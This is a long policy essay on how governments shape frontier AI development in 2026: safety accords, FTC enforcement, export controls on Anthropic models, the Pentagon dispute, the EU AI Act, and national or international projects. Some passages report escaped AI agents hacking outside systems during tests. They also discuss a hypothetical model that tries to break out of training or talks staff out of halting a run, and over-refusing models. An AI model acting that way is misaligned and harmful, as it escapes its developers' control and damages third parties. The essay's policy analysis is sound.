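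A safety-review bill failed to advance in Congress the same day. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's response to the recent run of safety failures. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete. The accord's text leaves room for later laws, so both readings are possible.

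Even without a penalty, the accord could change what happens inside a company. A board committee that receives a written warning from an auditor can't later claim it wasn't warned, which matters if shareholders or victims sue. The committee will be of little use if the company chooses a lenient auditor.

Five days later Trump announced a task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The administration now officially calls AI "Super Intelligence". The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

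The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate corrections. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that they also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is building the system through which developers will report hacks and other failures. Michael also wrote the memorandum that justified the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which gives the company less reason to volunteer bad news to him.

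### Requiring disclosure

California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks and makes large developers report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 13 minutes, so the fine mainly threatens a company's reputation.

The federal government has a broader tool in the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies in an investigation that began in the summer. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies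 had received similar demands.

The FTC could argue that a company deceived customers if it advertised a safeguard that it didn't use or that didn't work. It could also call a practice unfair if the practice caused substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by its benefits. Either theory would let the agency act without a new AI law. These cases usually end in an order that binds the company for many years, and the company faces heavy fines only if it breaks that order.

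If the FTC treated broken safety promises as deception, voluntary commitments, including those in the accord, would have some legal force. But the developers that promise most would also face the most legal risk, because a detailed safety framework gives the FTC many statements to check, while a company that promises almost nothing can hardly deceive anyone about its safeguards. Lawyers would therefore advise developers to write vaguer policies. The agency could reduce this problem by relying more on the ban on unfair practices, which doesn't depend on what a company has promised.

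### Blocking Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trump ruled out a mandatory licence in his order on testing. But ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering that foreigners, even those inside the United States, be barred from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

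The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the other company was reputedly Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier, and that Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

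The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, without first consulting the public. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

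Export law fits some parts of an AI service better than others:

- A model's weights are plainly a technology that a company could export. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- An answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this argument is plausible, but Harvard Law Review objects that the letter covered the models themselves and not particular answers.
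- Using a model over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Forlini says the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they went back on sale.

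The order therefore probably improved a safeguard, though the public can't check whether the original weakness was serious. The government acted without a published safety standard and reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. A company that can lose its best product overnight will take an official's next request seriously, but it may also conclude that good relations with the White House protect it better than good safeguards do. Days earlier, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous models, but with protections against political favouritism that the June letter lacked.

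### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government had spent the previous months trying to make Anthropic remove restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which had already cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of checks, gave the company a two-year agreement.

#### The terms

The contracts had always forbidden using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

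*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not switch Claude off or see how the Pentagon used it, so the company might never find out if the Pentagon broke the contract.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. Or it might instead declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

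Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

Losing the contract mattered little. Even at its full value of $200 million, it would have brought in about $75 million over nine months, or 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing and sales, and all three do business with the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic could not have stayed at the frontier.

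#### The courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the measures | |
| 8 April | | The judges refuse to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
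| 25 September | | The judges uphold the second designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

In her March order, Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. The Pentagon's technology chief nevertheless said the ban on Anthropic still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

In August Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification for its three measures was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them had been taken. Its lawyers had dropped the memorandum's main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into its models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.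 Lin pointed out that days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had considered forcing it to keep supplying Claude, and that the Pentagon went on negotiating with it afterwards.

The appeals court, however, upheld the designation under the second law, a 2018 act on the security of government supplies. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In April the court had weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

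The Pentagon's worry has some basis. Models refuse some requests because of their training, and an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential military technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. But the contract terms could not make Claude refuse anything. A general worry about refusals also applies to every developer's models, and the Pentagon could have addressed it by testing Claude or buying from another supplier.

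The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run for it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to hear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to hear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed three major panel decisions that favoured the executive.

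#### Pushing a careful developer in either direction

The Pentagon wanted fewer safeguards on Claude, and the Commerce Department wanted stronger ones. Only the Commerce Department succeeded, although the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a much greater loss. A single letter from a government can stop a company from selling a model, but forcing the company to supply it on terms the company rejects requires the cooperation of the people who build the model, or a court willing to compel them.

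The Pentagon may still get most of what it wants from other suppliers. If they accept "all lawful uses", it could use their models for surveillance and autonomous weapons even though Anthropic refused to allow this with Claude. Other developers also learned from the dispute what might happen to them if they refuse. Anthropic could afford years of legal fees and still went public. A smaller developer would probably have given in or never asked for the restrictions.

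If Lin's ruling survives, a developer will be fairly well protected against punishment for its opinions, but it will have little protection against an official who buys from someone else. More state power over developers does not always mean more safety, since Hegseth and Trump treated the safeguards themselves as the danger.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put national defence orders ahead of a company's other business and direct materials, services and facilities to defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump later cancelled, used another part of the act to make developers report very large training runs and their safety test results.

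It is unclear whether the act could have made Anthropic remove its two restrictions. The regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't offer the product. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions had been in every contract it had with the Pentagon and that it sold no version of Claude without them. But the Commerce Department can override such refusals, and no court has ruled on how these rules apply to an AI model.

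A president would probably need authorization from Congress to take over a developer completely. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so. Outright state ownership of a frontier developer would therefore be a much larger step than anything the government tried in 2026.

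The act could also help developers slow down. One section lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The government used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries during the pandemic, but has not used it to limit frontier models. Such an agreement would remove much of the legal risk that discourages developers from slowing down together, if the attorney general were willing to find that it served national defence and that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.

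### The European Union

The European Commission, unlike American officials, has a law written for general-purpose AI models. Developers have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

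The Commission can demand documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require changes. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains.

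If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 is $20 billion, its revenue for the year will be about $53 billion, and a fine in 2027 could reach $1.6 billion, or about two weeks of its spending on computing. A frontier developer could pay this once without much trouble. The threat of losing the European market is more serious, but it would not stop a company from training its next model in the United States.

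In December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their escaped agents hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The same article says some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover such testing.

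The companies' argument relies on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted researchers to be able to experiment without applying to a regulator first. If the escaped agents ran on unreleased models, the companies could say they were doing the work the exemption protects.

The Commission has two good replies. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real systems, though the companies could answer that they never meant to test them there. Second, the act requires developers of the riskiest models to deal with dangers that arise from a model's *development* as well as its sale or use, and that duty would mean little if it began only at release. The companies' position would be even weaker for any agents that ran on models already on sale.

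This dispute matters because developers increasingly use their strongest models internally to build the next ones. If the exemption is broad, the Commission can police the products Europeans buy but can do little about a dangerous model that its developer never releases. If the exemption is narrow, the EU could influence how American companies test and contain their models. No other public body can currently require those companies by law to do such testing and containment.

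### Whether the testing institutes are strong enough

A government with the power to block dangerous models also needs people who can recognise them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-equipped public body that tests frontier models, with more than 100 technical staff. But it depends on developers for access, because it has no legal right to see a model, demand more time to test it or delay its release. Most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

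The American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has agreements to test models from the leading American developers, but it is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, which would pay for a little over two hours of Anthropic's computing. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided access to major models before and after release but did not require the government to publish its findings.

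CAISI's position in Washington is not strong either. Trump's June order puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models are dangerous. The NSA has the secure facilities and hacking expertise for that job, but its skills are less useful for judging whether a model could help make a biological weapon or might deceive its developers. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, yet the administration acted on another company's warning about a weakness. Either CAISI had missed the weakness, or it had found it and officials did not think it serious enough to act on until the other company complained.

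| | AISI | CAISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Strong for a public body | Small | Limited, but it can appoint experts |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it |
| Right to delay or block a model | None | None | Can restrict sale in the EU |

The European Commission has the legal power to investigate developers, but Britain has more of the experts needed to do it. The Commission's AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025, and frontier models are just one part of their work. It could hire outside experts for an investigation, but many of the best work for developers or did so recently. Higher pay would help, as would a rule making developers pay for the tests without letting them choose the testers.

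All three would also need to start earlier. The summer's break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, and a review in the last 30 days before release might have begun only after the damage was done. To prevent a repeat, an institute would need the right to check how a developer contains a new model before the developer's staff let the model act as an agent.

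## Developers built or funded by a single state

A government that trained its own frontier models would not need a company's permission to inspect them. Its safety staff could test a model from the first day of training, and officials could order their own employees to stop the work. No government is known to train models at the frontier, but several have tried or considered ways to get closer to doing so.

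| Form | What the government does | What it adds that a private company lacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised national project | Puts the country's frontier development under one public authority | Power to shut out domestic rivals; state protection against theft | Concentrates power and may alarm other states |
| Stake in private developers | Owns shares | A public claim on profits, and perhaps votes | The government profits from rapid growth |
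| Public computing and research | Supplies chips, data and grants | Government data; research that need not make money | Too small to train frontier models |
| National model | Pays for a model under domestic control | A supply that no foreign government can cut off | Usually far behind the frontier |

### A single national project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has put all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project under its direct control. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. It doesn't argue for such a project. It assumes that AGI could threaten the whole world if its developers were careless, and that nobody yet knows how hard alignment will be. It therefore recommends that the project's leaders be ready to give up on building AGI quickly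 if the evidence is unfavorable.

The government could use the Defense Production Act to make the companies accept defence contracts that gave the project first claim on the large clusters of chips. It would not have to buy the companies. No other American developer could then get enough compute for a frontier training run. A few American cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the government would need to order only a handful of firms to comply. Existing products could probably stay on sale, since Anthropic, for one, uses most of its compute for research.

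Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The monopoly would also apply only within the country's borders, and it would weaken over time as better methods let developers train strong models on fewer chips.

The paper proposes seven safety features for the project, most of them adapted from older institutions.

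| Feature | How it would work | Example it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid reporting | Staff report on a fixed schedule, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a listed capability appears | CRITIC, the system that sends urgent intelligence to the president |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run | The cord with which a Toyota worker can stop the production line |
| Independent board | Civilian experts approve or forbid each major step | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
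| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general for single federal programmes |
| Crisis planning | A separate body tracks rival states and prepares for theft, threats of war and coups | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | The joint American and Soviet experiment on detecting nuclear tests in 1988 |
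| Limits on automated research | The board decides how far AI may speed up the project's own work | None |

Suppose an engineer suspects that a model is trying to break out of its training environment. The engineer tells a senior colleague on duty, who halts the run. That colleague has had no contact with the model, because a persuasive model might talk them out of halting the run. Staff then have about an hour to justify the pause in writing. If the threat looks credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within a few more hours.

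The board would also vote before and after the first stage of training, before the project's own staff used the model, and before the model gained access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. This is much stricter than the developers' own safety frameworks, because work stops unless someone can show that continuing is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that kept to these rules would probably have to pause, which would delay AGI.

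The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) had the opposite aim. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating that would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders ahead of almost all others. The recommendation contains no safety board, pause or limit on risk. It would leave private developers in place, so it could add money and speed without ending competition among them.

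Both plans could rely on the same law and the same chips. They would differ most if a test went badly, because a project that Congress had funded in order to win would be very hard to stop. The current administration has already shortened a planned review under this kind of pressure. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May for voluntary testing with a 90-day review window. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks told him that the window would slow American developers against China. The order he signed in June allowed up to 30 days.

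### Whether a national project would end a race or start one

The best argument for merging all the American developers into a single project is that the project would have only foreign rivals. An American company that stops now loses its lead within weeks, whereas a single project with a nine-month lead over China could run at half speed for 18 months before a Chinese developer caught up. The project could also set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful American company would take its place.

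Now suppose that the project alarms the Chinese government, which supports its own developers enough to make them 25% faster. They would catch up after 12 months instead of 18, and the frontier would then be six months behind schedule instead of nine. If they kept up that pace, the delay would disappear three years after the project began, and from then on AI would be more advanced than if the United States had never centralised it. The value of a national project therefore depends heavily on how China responds.

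*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. China's AI work shows none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in promoting it. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. This evidence is useful but can't rule out a secret Chinese programme. If the paper is right, an American national project might create the race that its supporters think is already under way.

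The same essay describes three ways a race could go wrong: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI. The essay is fairly cautious about predicting war, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. Leaders might take much greater risks if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself and expected the rival to gain a permanent advantage. They could also misjudge the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than missiles. A national project would probably make these dangers worse, because a project with top military priority cannot pass for ordinary business the way a company's training run can.

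Bad intelligence about a rival can also make a project less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the programme's incautious pace largely on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper therefore recommends separating the people who track China's progress from those who build the AI, because the builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

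Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race so that it could be careful later. With a healthy lead, it could spend some extra months on alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that this assumes China would accept American terms and not attack, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead this way. The assumption about Washington is more doubtful, because officials could use a lead to slow down but may prefer to extend it.

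#### Security

A developer can lose a long lead overnight if a thief copies its model's weights. RAND found that companies probably can't keep out the most capable states without government help. This is a strong argument for a national project, because the government could guard a few sites with its own counterintelligence officers instead of relying on several companies to protect themselves. But a breach would then expose the country's best work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union despite the project's extreme secrecy.

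#### Secrecy

Keeping a state project secret to protect it from spies would also exclude most of the people who now check developers' work. Employees of private developers were able to sign a public letter about pacing AI, and Jacob Coxon was able to explain publicly why he had resigned from Anthropic. Employees of a classified project could go to prison for revealing what alarmed them.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal procedure to replace public criticism. An employee could object anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the dispute instead of just recording it. The paper also suggests broader protection for whistleblowers. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but the danger from an AI model may be neither certain nor specific until it is too late. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed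 that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. These reforms are sensible, but they mostly send complaints to other officials who work under the same secrecy and may have the same reasons to continue.

#### Power

A few officials would control the most capable AI in the country, and perhaps in the world. The paper suggests choosing the board the way the government chooses its nuclear safety bodies. The president would nominate the members, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than a narrow majority of seats. The board would rule only on technical safety, so other officials would decide what the AI was for. If a group inside the project tried to seize power with the AI's help, the government would shut systems down or send in the military.

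That plan might stop a rogue team, but it would be useless against a threat from the president, who would command the military and choose the board. Legal independence may not protect the board. The paper's closest model for it is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commission's members without giving a reason. Private developers also concentrate power, but the government can restrain them, as it did Anthropic in June 2026. Only Congress and the courts could restrain a government project, and both would struggle to oversee secret technical work.

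A centralised project could change the pace of frontier AI more than any other measure available to a single country, for better or worse. The board would have a reasonable chance of being able to enforce a pause if Congress gave it binding powers before the project took over the chips, because officials who already had the monopoly would have little reason to accept such limits.

### Shares in private developers

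Owning part of a developer is a much smaller step, and in June 2026 the idea gained support from both the left and the right in American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. Days later, on 5 June, Trump said that his team would look into giving the public a stake. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). Buntz reports that officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares.

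OpenAI then offered the government a stake, but Anthropic had not discussed one with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). None of these proposals appears to have been carried out. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expects some of the largest public pension plans to profit from the AI boom long before the proposals take effect.

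A state can own shares in a company without controlling it. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 in return for $8.9 billion, most of it in grants it had already promised. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Among frontier developers, Anthropic has taken investment from the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and OpenAI from an Abu Dhabi state fund. These investments have had no visible effect on how either company handles safety.

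Sanders's tax would give the government very little power over Anthropic unless Congress also changed the voting rules. Half of the company's shares would have been worth about $750 billion when it went public, but a government that owned them would still lose a general shareholder vote to the founders, and the company's trust would still elect most of the directors.

Owning a stake in a developer could also make the government less willing to restrain it. If the government owned 10% of Anthropic and the share price fell by a fifth after it blocked a model, it would lose about $30 billion on paper. Governments sometimes accept losses for the sake of safety, but officials would have one more reason to allow a model whose safety was in doubt.

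The effect would depend on which companies the government had a stake in. If it had a stake only in OpenAI, it would gain whenever OpenAI took customers from Anthropic, and it might favour OpenAI as a regulator. If it owned equal shares of all the leading developers, it would gain little from any one of them winning the race. It would instead profit from the success of the whole industry, which a disaster at any developer could damage. Sanders's plan is therefore better suited to slowing the race than a deal with one company, although that was not its stated purpose.

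Foreign customers might object to either plan. The AI critic Gary Marcus told his followers that nobody abroad would trust a company partly owned by the US government, and compared this distrust to how Americans view the Chinese company Huawei. Buntz reports that both Marcus and Simon Koser, who co-founded an AI startup, said the French developer Mistral would likely benefit.

### The Genesis Mission

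In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. In the order that created it, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is connecting the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories so that researchers can train scientific models on them and automate experiments. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

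The frontier developers are partners in the Genesis Mission rather than rivals to it. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia, signed memoranda of understanding with the administration in December 2025. The government can offer them scientific data that no company could collect for itself.

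The Genesis Mission's budget is small by its partners' standards. The department announced $320 million for it that December, which would pay for three days of Anthropic's computing. Its largest planned machine, Solstice, will have 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw 0.2 gigawatts, a tenth of what Anthropic was using at the start of 2026. That is enough for serious research on large models, but the programme has not produced a general-purpose model that competes with those of its partners.

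A public programme of this size could influence the frontier more if it worked on alignment and gave the results away. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so a government has reason to share such research even with an adversary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those locks didn't make the weapons more powerful, but some alignment research also makes AI more capable.

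### China's mixture of public and private money

China spends far more public money on AI than any of these American programmes. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that the Chinese government would invest about $56 billion in AI that year. Most of this public money goes into chips, data centres and power. Local governments also subsidise computing and invest in developers. City-owned funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, for example, invested in Z.ai in 2025.

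China's frontier AI developers include privately funded companies that compete with one another, so treating them as one state project is misleading. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose founder paid for its early models, and large private technology companies have backed Moonshot. Both publish their models' weights, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it wanted to keep the technology a military secret.

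State direction has also caused setbacks. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips and delayed the model. The government wanted to make China less dependent on American suppliers, but it unintentionally slowed one of the country's best developers.

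### National models

Switzerland's Apertus is a clear example of a model built with public money. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can examine how they made it. They also left out of the training data any material from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it. Few private developers would publish this much, because it would help their competitors and expose them to copyright lawsuits.

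The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ in total. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released two months before Apertus, took about 80 times as many. Apertus did roughly as well on tests of general knowledge as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, released in July 2024, but was weaker at mathematics and programming.

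South Korea's programme is larger and more ambitious. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models, with about 530 billion won ($380 million) in support, and planned to eliminate teams along the way. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from a Chinese model. LG's entry, K-EXAONE, scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index that month, about 64% of the leading models' score of about 50. That is well below the 95% goal, although the index was not the government's official measure.

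The table compares the programmes. The time lags for Apertus and K-EXAONE are rough estimates.

| Programme | Public money | Computing | Best model | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | $320 million announced in December 2025 | 100,000 chips planned for its largest machine | No general-purpose model of its own | Uses its partners' models |
| China | About $56 billion forecast for 2025, mostly infrastructure | Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute | Open-weight models 12 points behind the leader in October 2026 | Six or seven months in cyber capabilities |
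| Apertus | About $25 million, plus time on a public supercomputer | Up to about 4,000 chips | Similar to a mid-sized open model of 2024 | Two years or more at release |
| South Korea | $380 million | About 500 to 1,000 chips per team at first | K-EXAONE, 32 points in January 2026 | About a year |

### Influence on the frontier developers

Apertus and the Korean models have given their countries an alternative supplier, but there is no good evidence that they have done more. No frontier developer has published its full training data since Apertus appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic have no commercial reason to respond to a model that few of their customers would switch to.

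An alternative supplier is still worth having. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a Swiss hospital or ministry that ran Apertus on its own computers could keep working. Its model would have been much weaker, perhaps good enough for translating or summarising documents but not for defending a network against the latest attacks. A country that wants bargaining power over American companies, as well as a reserve for emergencies, needs a model its businesses would willingly use. South Korea has a better chance of building one than Switzerland, but its budget would cover less than four days of Anthropic's computing.

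Chinese developers have affected American ones. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Sam Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and OpenAI published the weights of two models that August. But R1 was privately funded. The state had helped build the industry around DeepSeek by training engineers and expanding the power supply, and it is hard to say how much later a model like R1 would have appeared without that help.

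Fear of China has probably affected American policy more than any particular Chinese programme has. The commission used it in 2024 to argue for a crash project, and Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks used it to argue against the 90-day review. To that extent, China's support for AI has already made the American government less willing to slow down its own developers.

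## Joint international projects

A national AI project could frighten other countries into starting their own. They would have less reason to do so if they belonged to the project and could see what it was building. Supporters often call this idea "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the name for three different things:

- a shared research laboratory, where scientists from the member countries could use more compute than any university can afford
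- a safety institute with enough compute to study very large models, but no plan to build the most capable ones
- an exclusive project, the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI

Only an exclusive project would control the frontier directly. A shared laboratory might do good research and a safety institute might find better safeguards, but OpenAI and Google could keep developing frontier AI without either. An exclusive project would need an enforced ban on rivals, because private developers would otherwise overtake it whenever it stopped to run tests.

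The forum post *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* compares an exclusive AI project to CERN, but no ban stops other countries from building a bigger particle collider. CERN leads because nobody else has been willing to pay for one, whereas several companies are already paying for frontier AI.

Most of the slowdown in AI would also come from the ban. If governments could stop every large training run outside the project, frontier AI would stop advancing whether or not they built a laboratory. The laboratory would give them a reason to accept the ban, since members could still hope for new medicines and other benefits of advanced AI.

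### Three designs

#### An American-led partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The allies could include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Governments, companies and large investors would split the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but Belfield doesn't specify each party's share.

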